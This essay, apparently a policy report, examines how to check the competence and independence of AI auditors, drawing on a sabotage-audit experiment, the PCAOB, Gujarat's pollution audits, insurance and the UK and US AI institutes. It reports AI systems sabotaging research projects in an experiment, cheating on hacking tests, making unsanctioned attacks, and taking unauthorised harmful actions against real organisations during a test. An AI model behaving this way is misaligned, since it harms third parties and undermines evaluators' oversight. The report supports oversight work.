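One impressive discovery can also make an audit look more thorough than it was. In one sabotaged project, four of five auditors fully identified one major flaw, but none of the five found the other two.

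Ninety minutes is much shorter than the month that METR's review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report took, so the experiment is stronger evidence about quick checks than about long reviews. Shenoy and colleagues also think more experienced safety researchers might do much better.

Individual skill also varies a lot. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 auditors tried to provoke failures in AI systems, with and without an AI assistant. The assistant raised the average share of successful attempts from 4% to 14.2%, but 35 of the auditors had no success with or without it. An organisation's average score could therefore mislead a customer about the people it sends, so it is better to test the team that will do the job.

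### Are planted faults a fair test?

Planted faults can be easier to find than real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a specific behaviour into a model changes a small part of it, which may leave clearer traces than a tendency that develops throughout training. Testers can also only plant the kinds of fault they have thought of. Liu and Yang wrote a simple program that found all 24 flaws, but they knew which three kinds to look for. Auditors in a test also know that something may be wrong. Those in the sabotage experiment knew that each project had a 50% chance of being sabotaged, while a real auditor may have seen only clean files for months.

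But most real faults are accidents that nobody is trying to hide, so a planted fault can also be harder to find. The saboteur knew each project's honest result before starting on the false one, an advantage a real saboteur might lack. Nobody found any of the flaws in the attacks that the saboteur had rated hardest to catch.

For these reasons, an evaluator who finds 80% of planted faults may not find 80% of real ones. Planted faults are more useful for comparing evaluators who take the same test and for exposing incompetent ones. Missing simple faults is strong evidence of incompetence, though finding them is only modest evidence of skill.

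### Proficiency tests

Medical and chemical laboratories already take comparative tests of this kind, called proficiency tests. An organiser sends the same sample to many laboratories to measure, then compares their results with the known value or the consensus. A laboratory that keeps getting wrong results has to find out why, and may lose its accreditation.

An organiser could test AI evaluators on an open-weight model that contains planted faults. Every evaluator would get the same copy, number of days and access, and the organiser would publish how many faults and false alarms each one reported. Each round would need a new model, since the answers would spread once the results came out.

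Laboratories that recognise a test sample may handle it more carefully than a patient's blood. Evaluators could likewise assign their best staff to a proficiency test and junior staff to the next client. Organisers can address this by disguising the test as ordinary work, but with AI they need a developer's help. A developer might let the organiser add a false safety record to the files an auditor is about to examine, provided that someone outside the audit team knew about it and removed it before anyone relied on the audit's result.

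### Sending in a second team

A second audit can find flaws the first one missed, even when nobody has planted any. In the sabotage experiment, Shenoy and colleagues gave half credit for partly identifying a flaw, and the average auditor scored 21.9%. Taking the better of two auditors' answers on each flaw raised the score to 33.9%, and combining all the audits of each project, of which there were three to six, raised it to 47%. These gains assume that someone can tell the correct answers from the wrong ones.

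Comparing two teams' findings also gives a rough estimate of how many faults both missed. Suppose one team finds 12 faults and another finds 10, with six on both lists. The second team caught half of what the first team found, so its 10 faults are probably about half of the total, which would be 20. Together the teams found 16, so they missed about four. This estimate will be too low if some faults are hard for everyone to find. In the sabotage experiment, 16 of the 33 planted flaws escaped every human auditor who could have found them.

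A full second audit could double the cost, so repeating only part of the work makes more sense, as researchers did to check pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a separate auditor redo an AI audit with equivalent access. The developer would have to agree to this in advance and keep the version of the model the first team tested.

Brundage and colleagues also want published statistics on how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Frequent disagreement would be a bad sign, since two teams that contradict each other cannot both be right. Agreement is harder to interpret because auditors with the same training and tools may share a blind spot. For example, GPT-6 Astra missed the same planted flaw in the stroke models all three times.

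### Checking old reports against later events

After an accident, anyone can compare what happened with what the evaluator concluded beforehand, as investigators did with the FAA's approval of the 737 MAX.

Serious accidents are too rare to be a good way to judge most evaluators, and an evaluator with a clean record may just have been lucky. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rated FirstEnergy a good performer while acid was eating through the reactor lid at the company's Davis-Besse plant. Smaller surprises happen more often. For example, a user might get a model to do something an evaluator had concluded it couldn't do, or a developer might discover that a safeguard had been off during a test.

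Such a comparison only works if the original report is specific enough to be proved wrong. Almost nothing short of a disaster could contradict a statement that risk is "low", but another team could refute a claim that a model cannot complete a particular kind of cyberattack with a few days of work. Evaluators could also attach probabilities to their predictions, so that outsiders could check over many reports whether events rated at 10% happen about one time in ten. Outsiders would still need to hear about incidents inside AI companies, which often become public only if the company discloses them.

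### How the PCAOB inspects auditors

Most customers cannot run any of these tests, so they rely on accreditation, in which a recognised body certifies that an evaluator meets set requirements. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting AI auditing organisations based on their qualified staff and quality-management systems. These are useful minimum requirements, but an organisation could meet both and still miss serious faults. Accreditation would be better evidence of competence if it also required evaluators to do well at finding planted faults.

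Someone also has to check auditors' work after they qualify. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) does this for the firms that audit public companies. Congress created it in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. It inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least once every three years.

According to the PCAOB, inspectors review parts of a firm's audits and of its quality control system. They choose most audits by risk and some at random, as Ho and Flook report in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*. The firm sees a draft report and has 30 days to challenge it. The PCAOB initially keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private, but publishes them if the firm does not fix the problems within 12 months, as it did in one case in March (PCAOB, 2026).

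The most widely used measure is the share of inspected audits in which the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. Ho and Flook give these rates for the six largest firms:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

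The PCAOB reports that the rate for all inspected firms fell from 46% in 2023 to 39% in 2024. Auditors of brokerage firms do much worse, with inspectors finding faults in 66% of the audits they selected in 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says*, 2026).

These figures do not mean the companies' accounts were wrong. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* adds that the inspected audits may not be typical of a firm's work. The centre represents audit firms, which have an interest in playing down bad results, but a sample chosen for risk does tend to contain more problems than a random one.

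### Better auditors or a softer inspector?

The combined rate for the Big Four, the first four firms in the table, fell from 20% in 2024 to 8% in 2025. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) doubts that the audits improved so quickly. The SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, had cut the board's budget and staff and replaced all but one of its members. The dates of the four reports were also spread over nine weeks, whereas the previous year's reports all had the same date. The post suggests that firms may have persuaded the board or the SEC to remove some findings, but says that this is speculation.

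The post puts the odds of chance alone producing such a fall at 1 in 14,000. That makes bad luck in the earlier sample an unlikely explanation, but the calculation does not show whether the cause was better audits, milder inspectors or a different choice of audits to inspect. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The rates were already falling in 2024, before the new board took office, and the two smaller firms improved as well, so some of the improvement is probably real. Outsiders cannot tell how much, because the law keeps the firms' challenges to draft findings secret. They have the same difficulty interpreting a clean report on an AI model.

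Auditors complain that inspections reward box-ticking. An inspector can spot a missing document more easily than a poor judgment, so firms have a reason to put their effort into documentation. CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair Jim Logothetis addresses the board’s credibility problem* reports a call for the PCAOB to distinguish better between genuine errors and "paperwork issues". The board eased its quality-control standard for audit firms in September 2026, according to Cohn's *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard* (2026).

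The complaint is reasonable when the missing paperwork would have changed nothing. But without records, a second auditor cannot repeat the work or tell whether the first auditor did it.

The PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, also wants inspectors to use audit firms' internal assessments to decide which clients and accounts to examine (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program*, 2026). Firms know their own weak spots, and he said the change could allow more inspections. But the change would also let firms influence where inspectors look, much as Boeing's managers chose which questions reached the FAA. Choosing more audits at random would limit that influence.

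### An inspector for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a non-profit that would set standards, inspect auditors' work, and be able to fine auditors or take away their accreditation. A government would have the final say on its standards. As a private body, it could pay more than the civil service and so compete for experts.

They expect box-ticking to be a danger here too. Once a measure becomes a target, people work to improve the measure rather than what it is meant to track, and a standard that takes years to revise may test for outdated risks. They propose fixing the goals of an audit in general terms and letting the methods change. This gives inspectors more room for judgment, so they need to be at least as expert as the auditors they inspect.

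The PCAOB can examine 64 audits at one large firm in a year. An AI inspector might have only a handful of frontier audits to inspect across the whole industry, too few for a meaningful deficiency rate. It would have to study each one closely and use planted faults to get a larger sample. Evaluators' confidentiality agreements would also have to let inspectors read the evidence behind a report, including material the developer had kept from the public.

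Such a body could be captured too, since the people best qualified to run it would mostly come from AI companies or from the auditors it inspects. To reduce this risk, Brundage and colleagues want many board members from outside both industries, clear rules on conflicts of interest and several sources of funding. They also suggest that several governments share the power to appoint and remove board members, so that no single government controls the body. The PCAOB has no such protection from the SEC. The SEC has also cut the PCAOB chair's pay by 52%, according to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*.

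Outsiders would still need a way to check the inspector. It could publish every finding it dropped or softened after an auditor objected, along with the reason, and redact only what would expose a developer's secrets. It could also release its planted-fault tests once it stopped using them. Other researchers could then run the tests and see whether the inspector had been passing auditors who missed obvious faults.

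## Who should choose and pay the auditor?

A skilled auditor that finds a serious fault in an AI model still has to decide how plainly to report it. If the developer hired the auditor and can replace it next time, the auditor may lose a valuable client by being candid. Leniency is also risky, because someone may later discover what the auditor left out.

A simple model with invented numbers shows how the two risks compare. Let *q* be the chance that someone exposes a lenient report, and *L* what the auditor would then lose in fines, lawsuits and reputation. Let *d* be the chance that candour costs the auditor future work, and *V* the value of that work. An auditor who cares only about money gains by candour when

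q × L > d × V

Suppose *q* is 10%, *L* is $30 million, *d* is 50% and *V* is $10 million. Leniency then costs the auditor an expected $3 million and candour an expected $5 million, so the auditor has a financial reason to be lenient even if the developer offers no bribe and makes no threat.

Two reforms can reverse this result. The first is to have an outside body assign the auditor, so that the developer can no longer drop it for a bad report. If that cut *d* to 10%, candour would cost only $1 million. The second is the back-check, in which another team repeats part of the work. Suppose it repeats one audit in five and finds half the faults that a lenient auditor left out. The chance of exposure then rises from 10% to 19%, and the cost of leniency rises to $5.7 million, slightly more than the cost of candour. This depends on the second team's competence. If it finds only a third of those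 faults, leniency costs $4.8 million, which is less than candour costs.

Punishment also works less well on an auditor with little to lose. A small non-profit might have only $5 million at stake. Even with both reforms, being lenient would cost it about $950,000, which is still less than the $1 million it would lose by being candid.

METR charges no fees for its risk assessments, so in its case *V* would be the value of future access to AI models and company records. Auditors who took the job because they worry about AI may well resist the pressure that the model describes.

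### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on these reforms comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. A 1996 court order required many heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured emissions three times a year and reported to the state regulator. Under the seemingly strict rules, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

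The plants chose and paid their own auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. At the lower price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed 233 of them in the new system and left the other 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

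- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

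Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. Back-checks showed that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of their readings as just below the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied with the law.

The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants in the new one. They evidently knew how to measure pollution, but the old system had discouraged them from reporting it. The reform therefore worked by fixing auditors' incentives. Its success is weaker evidence about AI evaluation, where auditors may also lack the skill to find faults.

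Plants responded to the better audits by polluting less. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the drop was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants in the old system account for part of the difference between the two systems, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the most extreme readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

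The dirtiest plants cut their pollution the most, probably because the regulator was most likely to act against them. The regulator threatened to close the plant or had its utilities cut off in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was only slightly over. Honest reports changed behaviour mainly where a plant expected the regulator to act on them.

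Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the four parts. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but it began at the same time for every plant in the new system. The researchers argue that the parts work best together. Without back-checks, for example, a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report.

### What Gujarat did next

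The regulator approved changes to its audit scheme in 2012, according to 3ie, which supported the study. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the economists' research network, J-PAL, describes the statewide system that followed in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, so neither the plant nor an official can pick one, and the plant pays a fixed fee. The new guidelines also require someone to double-check the auditors' work, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*.

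Gujarat thus still made polluters pay for their audits but no longer let them choose the auditor. It is uncertain whether the statewide system works as well as the experiment did, because J-PAL gives no measurements from it. Duflo and colleagues had warned that the effects might fade, for instance if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

India's national rules (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025) also call for random assignment. But they leave fees to later guidelines, and an auditor's listed duties include audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company. If companies can use that clause to choose their own auditors, the old conflict of interest could return. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* criticises the rules for gaps in transparency and in who holds authority.

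### Would the same reforms work for AI?

Pollution auditors and back-checkers took the same measurements with the same equipment, so a large gap between their figures was suspicious. But two honest AI evaluators can disagree about whether a model is dangerous, so a back-check of an AI audit would work best on narrower questions, such as whether the first team ran the tests it described and reported all the results.

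Gujarat also had many more participants, with 42 audit firms in the first year. If there were six frontier developers and three qualified evaluators, each evaluator would audit two developers at a time and would soon have audited all six. A developer that could not choose its auditor might still control the evaluator's free use of models, its access for other research, and some of the best jobs open to the evaluator's staff. Assigning auditors would reduce *d*, but probably by less than it did in Gujarat.

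*Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) found a similar problem in a mathematical model of an auditing market with 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. Cutting the number of companies to about 10 weakened the benefits of rewarding good auditors, while cutting the number of auditors to 10 made no difference.

Duflo and colleagues suggest that a small market has one advantage, because auditors guard their reputations more carefully when there are few of them. They add that recent American history shows this is not enough without oversight. They also recommend assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn about a client, as an AI evaluator clearly does. An evaluator assigned to a developer for two or three years could follow several models, and the developer could not end the arrangement early because of a critical report.

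The regulator in Gujarat could close a plant that refused an audit, but about 30% of the plants still submitted no report in a given year, some because they disputed that the rule applied to them. If AI developers could opt out of an assignment system without penalty, those with the most to hide would have the most reason to do so.

The accuracy bonus is harder to copy. In Bova's model, a government that pays AI auditors for each fault they find can destroy the market for good auditing. Companies that expect a capable auditor behave safely, so the auditor finds little and earns little. NASA's software checkers also struggled to show their worth when they found nothing. Bova recommends paying auditors for every audit unless evidence emerges that they missed something they should have caught. This scheme depends on the government discovering what auditors missed, which again requires expert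 back-checks.

### Enron and the rating agencies

The energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud, is the usual warning about auditors who depend on their clients. In 2000 it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) says that Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it did not want to upset a valuable client.

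Even if Andersen had sold Enron no consulting, it would still have had $25 million a year in audit fees to lose. Many people concluded that auditors should not sell consulting to the companies they audit, but that rule would have left this conflict of interest in place.

Research on credit-rating agencies, which usually charge the companies whose debt they rate, is more informative than one scandal about how often such payments affect an auditor's judgment. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Griffin and Tang of complex debt securities rated by a single agency. The team that issued the ratings was closer to the business side and less accurate than the team that monitored them afterward. The gap between the two teams' judgments also predicted later downgrades.

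Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. The agencies may also have used different methods, but that alone would not easily explain why the gap grew with the amount of business at stake.

### Who else could pay?

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to payment by the developer, but recommend none because there is so little evidence. The alternatives differ in who can select or dismiss the auditor, and in who pays for training, tools and research between audits.

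| Who pays | Who selects the auditor | Who can dismiss it | Who funds skill between audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Developer | Developer | Auditor, from its profits |
| Industry levy | Body that runs the fund | The same body | The fund, if it makes grants |
| Regulator's pool | Regulator | Regulator | Regulator, if its budget allows |
| Philanthropy | Evaluator and developer, by agreement | Donor can stop the money; developer can stop the access | Donor |
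| Customers | A large customer or a group of them | The same customers | Usually nobody |
| Insurers | Insurer, which the developer chose | Insurer | Insurer, if it sells enough policies |

The last column matters because a standing team costs much more than a single audit brings in. Thirty people at $350,000 each, the midpoint of the range METR has advertised for researchers, would cost $10.5 million a year, excluding computing power. At $600,000 for a basic audit, the upper end of Brundage and colleagues' estimate, covering those salaries would take about 18 audits a year, or three from each of six developers. An evaluator that depends on fees for single audits will be tempted to keep a smaller staff or sell other services to developers.

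A levy on large developers could easily raise enough to pay assessors. Koivula and Tlaie propose that each large developer pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a shared fund. They estimate that each company would pay about $10 million to $50 million. Six companies paying the lowest amount would raise $60 million a year, enough for several teams of thirty. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Koivula and Tlaie also want to rotate assessors who work with only one company.

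One proposal is for the Frontier Model Forum to start a fund to pay auditors. The forum's members are developers, and a company could leave a voluntary fund after a report it disliked. A legal duty to pay would prevent this. So would a regulator's pool, in which the government collects the money and assigns the auditors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly bills power companies for inspections they cannot refuse. But a pool makes auditors depend on the government.

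Philanthropy can pay for years of tool-building before any client wants the result. Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropic funding unpredictable and too small to support a full system of assessment. Donors can also have conflicts of interest, since some would-be AI safety donors may have made their money at a developer and still own its shares. And a donor cannot make a developer open its records.

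Customers have a reason to want honest audits, but each would prefer that another customer pay. A government department or large bank could get around this by buying only audited models, but customers would still care mostly about harm to themselves. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, makes this point in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026). Manufacturers pay the safety laboratory UL to test their products, and he thinks this works because faulty products usually injure the people who buy them. But a cyberattack by an AI system might harm a company that had never dealt with its developer.

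Taking away the developer's power to select and dismiss its auditor seems more important than changing who pays. A compulsory levy would do this if a body outside the industry assigned the auditors. That body should also give evaluators multi-year grants that don't depend on how many audits they do. The Gujarat experiment supports independent assignment, but nobody has tested the grants.

### A limit on income from one client

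Accountants also try to control dependence by limiting how much of a firm's income comes from one client. *Revisions to the Fee-related Provisions of the Code* (2021), from IESBA, the international ethics board for accountants, sets the limit at 15% of the audit firm's total fees. This limit applies to clients in which the public has a strong interest, such as listed companies. If a client's fees exceed it two years in a row, the firm must consider having an outside accountant review the audit before it signs its opinion. After five years above the limit, the firm has to resign. The 15% rule was still in the code in March 2024, according to IRBA's *Summary of Prohibitions in the IESBA Code Applicable to Audits of PIEs* (2024).

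If an auditor may get no more than 15% of its revenue from any one client, its total revenue must be at least 6.7 times its largest client's fee. A $3 million audit would require an auditor with at least $20 million in revenue. An AI evaluator with six clients paying equal fees would break the rule, because each would supply 16.7% of its income. It would need a seventh client or some other income.

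Equal fees are also unlikely. Suppose one developer wants a continuous audit for $6 million a year and the other five pay $2 million each. The evaluator earns $16 million, and the largest client supplies 37.5% of it. To cut that share to 15%, the evaluator would need another $24 million from other sources, for a total of $40 million.

If a rule limits the share of income an evaluator can receive from any one developer, a small specialist may need other income. It could get that money from donors or by selling consulting, which creates a new conflict of interest. A large consulting firm would meet the limit easily, so a strict limit could push small specialists out of the market. The limit also makes it harder for several evaluators to compete, because each would have few clients. If three evaluators had two developers each, each developer would supply about half of its evaluator's audit income.

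An auditor can meet the limit and still depend on a client. The $52 million Andersen received from Enron was far below 15% of its revenue, which was in the billions. But the partners and the office that handled Enron could still depend on it heavily, a risk IESBA warns about in its rules. METR would meet the limit for Anthropic because it charges the company nothing, yet it relies on Anthropic for access. An AI rule should at least count the value of free model use as income.

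IESBA allows an exception to the five-year rule when there is no viable alternative firm. A regulatory or professional body must agree that the auditor should stay, and an outside accountant must review the auditor's work each year before the auditor signs its opinion. This arrangement suits AI evaluation better than forced resignation. An evaluator that gets 30% of its income from one developer could keep the job if another evaluator examined the evidence before the report came out.

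### Could insurers choose the auditors?

Weil would have insurers choose and pay the auditor. He objects to proposals for independent verification organisations, private auditors that governments would license but developers would typically select and pay. He wants the law to require frontier developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated the danger would have to pay the claims, so it would have a reason to find competent evaluators and listen to them. It could also refuse to renew a policy until the developer fixed a problem.

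Insurers have funded safety evaluators before. In 1894, fire insurers backed the laboratory that became UL because they paid when faulty wiring burned down a building. American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians. The Institute for Law & AI adds that insurers profit from any reduction in risk after they sell a policy, so they monitor customers and encourage them to be careful.

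This depends on developers being liable for the harm they cause. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, say insurance probably will not work without liability. If courts rarely made developers pay damages, insurers would have few claims to pay.

The main difficulty for insurers is setting a price. They usually estimate future losses from past ones, but nobody has records of AI catastrophes. Ten years without a catastrophe would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with an annual chance as high as 26%. On that evidence alone, a fair premium for $1 billion of cover could be anywhere from almost nothing to $260 million a year.

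Weil replies that insurers have never waited for good statistics. They covered satellite launches before they had a history of satellite losses, and sold cyber insurance while still collecting data. An insurer could base its price on a model's training compute, test results and uses, and charge more where the risk was unclear. A developer could then lower its premium by being easier to examine.

Cyber insurance is a less encouraging example than Weil suggests. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says the market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security well enough to make them improve it. It adds that insurers cannot see which AI models their customers use or whether the promised controls exist. Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief* reports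 the view that mandatory audits would let insurers write clearer policies. Insurers would therefore need competent auditors before they could price AI risk well, so the supply of auditors cannot depend on insurance alone.

Extreme losses are a separate problem because no insurer could pay for them. If a disaster costing $1 trillion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the expected harm is $1 billion a year. An insurer whose policy pays up to $10 billion has an expected payout of only $10 million a year, or 1% of the expected harm. It therefore has little reason to spend more than a few million dollars a year investigating the danger.

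Weil accepts that an insurer would have no more at stake in such a disaster than a paid auditor. He would make insurers publish their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the risks that premiums do not cover. He also argues that precautions against smaller losses, such as better security and closer monitoring, reduce extreme risks too. This is plausible for stolen models and weak containment, but less convincing for a model that hides its aims, because it might cause no claims until it caused a very large one.

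Other proposals try to put more money behind the promise to pay:

- AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds. Investors would put up the money in advance and lose some or all of it if a defined disaster happened, so payment would not depend on an insurer staying solvent.
- Oxford Law Blogs (2025) discusses making developers share liability for one another's catastrophes. They might then insure each other through a mutual, as many large American law firms do, and would have a reason to care about their rivals' safety.
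- Trout (2024) would have the government cover developers directly and charge each a premium based on its risk. He concedes that governments could not pay for an existential disaster either.

Each of these arrangements still needs someone to judge how dangerous a developer's systems are. Bond investors would have to price the risk, and so would the government under Trout's scheme. A mutual would have plenty of technical knowledge, but its members would be the companies under review.

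Mandatory insurance looks most useful for fairly common losses that an insurer can afford, such as fraud or damage by a faulty AI agent. Insurers would see enough claims to learn which evaluators were right. For catastrophic risks, a public body or an independent fund would still have to appoint the auditor, because an insurer could keep choosing a lenient one for years without losing money.

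## Are government evaluators safer from capture?

A government can test AI models itself instead of choosing an auditor. Its testers take no fees from developers, so no developer can drop them after a bad report. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) argued in 2024 that state-backed evaluators are also better placed to judge risks to national security. But government evaluators still need access to developers' models, they recruit many of the same people as private evaluators, and their own government may dislike what they find.

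Britain and the United States set up their evaluators in November 2023. The American one belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. President Trump's administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI.

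The table draws mainly on the two bodies' own descriptions, including NIST's *Careers at CAISI*, and on Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in summer 2026.

| | UK AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Part of a government department | Research unit of NIST; no law sets out its role |
| Budget | £66 million a year | $10 million a year, plus a $10 million loan spread over two years |
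| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of UK AISI's total |
| Pay | Civil-service salary plus an allowance for technical skills | Federal pay rules |
| Where staff come from | Developers, universities, non-profits, intelligence agencies | Developers, government, measurement science; US citizens only |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| Publication | Regularly publishes results | White House officials ordered a pause in June 2026 |
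| Power to compel | None | None |

Transformer puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's. The Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), puts it at about eight times. The loan, which adds $5 million a year, seems to explain the difference.

### How Britain built its evaluator

UK AISI had just over 30 researchers in May 2024 and more than 100 technical staff by 2026. Several of its leaders came from developers. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

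Ordinary civil-service pay would have made such people hard to recruit. In 2025 UK AISI's job adverts offered technical staff about £65,000 to £145,000, made up of a standard government salary and an allowance for technical skills. At the top of the range the allowance was larger than the salary. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute still pays less than the private sector. Its highest offer is also well below $250,000, the bottom of METR's advertised range for researchers.

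UK AISI has far more staff than CAISI, probably because CAISI has little money for new posts. At the end of September 2026, none of CAISI's six teams was hiring. Pay does not explain the difference, because US federal rules cap most civil servants' pay at just under $200,000, which is close to UK AISI's top rate.

Money also let UK AISI build Inspect, a free software platform for testing AI models, and the institute has priority access to government supercomputers. According to the science department, DSIT, Inspect has become an international reference point for AI evaluation. Outsiders who use Inspect can spot mistakes in it, and future recruits can learn it before they apply. But if everyone uses it, a fault could affect many evaluators' results at once.

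### The Zero Energy test

UK AISI tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, gives the results for its hardest range so far, Zero Energy. Unlike earlier ranges, it contained no weak point for the model to find. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months building the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

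OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in 12 runs are consistent with a true success rate above about 74%, though only on this one network.

The median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so all 12 probably cost around $2,000. Making a range hard enough to be informative cost more, and the range stopped being hard the first time UK AISI used it. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, said his staff had expected it to last much longer.

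UK AISI also disclosed that it had set up the network wrongly, which let the models reach more of the company's internal systems at the start than it had intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the models had no passwords but began as if an attacker already had a foothold. The result is therefore good evidence that these models can work their way through a well-protected network, but weaker evidence that they could get into one from outside. UK AISI plans to test the two abilities separately in the next version. The simulated company also had no security staff watching for intruders, and OpenAI's usual safeguards against hacking were off.

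The institute had little time to correct such an error. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI published its own safety report on 17 November. The median successful run took 15.4 hours. If the testers had noticed the error halfway through testing, they would have had about two days to repair the range and start again.

A more serious failure had happened in July. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes another cyber test in which AI agents had internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, they took unauthorised and potentially harmful action against real people and organisations. AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed. It admitted that some of its instructions to the agents were faulty and that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test in real time. It said it planned to have METR carry out an independent review.

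Outsiders know about both mistakes because UK AISI reported them, which is to its credit. A less candid evaluator could have made the same mistakes without anyone finding out, so government evaluators need outside inspection as much as private ones do.

### Does voluntary access soften the reports?

UK AISI relies on developers' goodwill because no law requires them to share their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that its early access to new models has been under threat. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation increase.

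An evaluator in this position might avoid embarrassing a company, but UK AISI has published some unwelcome findings. In July it reported that models had cheated in every one of its tests of hacking ability. On 28 September it reported that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Six weeks later it was testing an unreleased OpenAI model again, so the report did not end its access. The Zero Energy result is a weaker sign of independence because it supported the "Critical" rating for hacking ability that OpenAI had already given both models.

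Voluntary access may have more effect on what UK AISI leaves unsaid. In its reports, the institute mostly describes what a model can do, and does not rule on whether the developer should release it. This is partly because the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* originally gave it the job of informing policy and supplying technical tools for regulation. But if it regularly told companies to hold back their models, they would probably be less willing to share the next one.

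Outsiders could look for bias by comparing UK AISI's reports on closed models with its reports on open-weight ones, which it can test without the developer's permission. The institute has published findings on Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. If, after allowing for real differences between the models, its reports on these were consistently harsher or more complete, its need for access to closed models would be a likely reason.

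Some members of Parliament want to end this dependence. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November, lists the lack of legal powers to access models among the gaps in British policy. Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) reports that in October the government proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect AI companies and test their systems. But in December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports his warning that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it acted alone.

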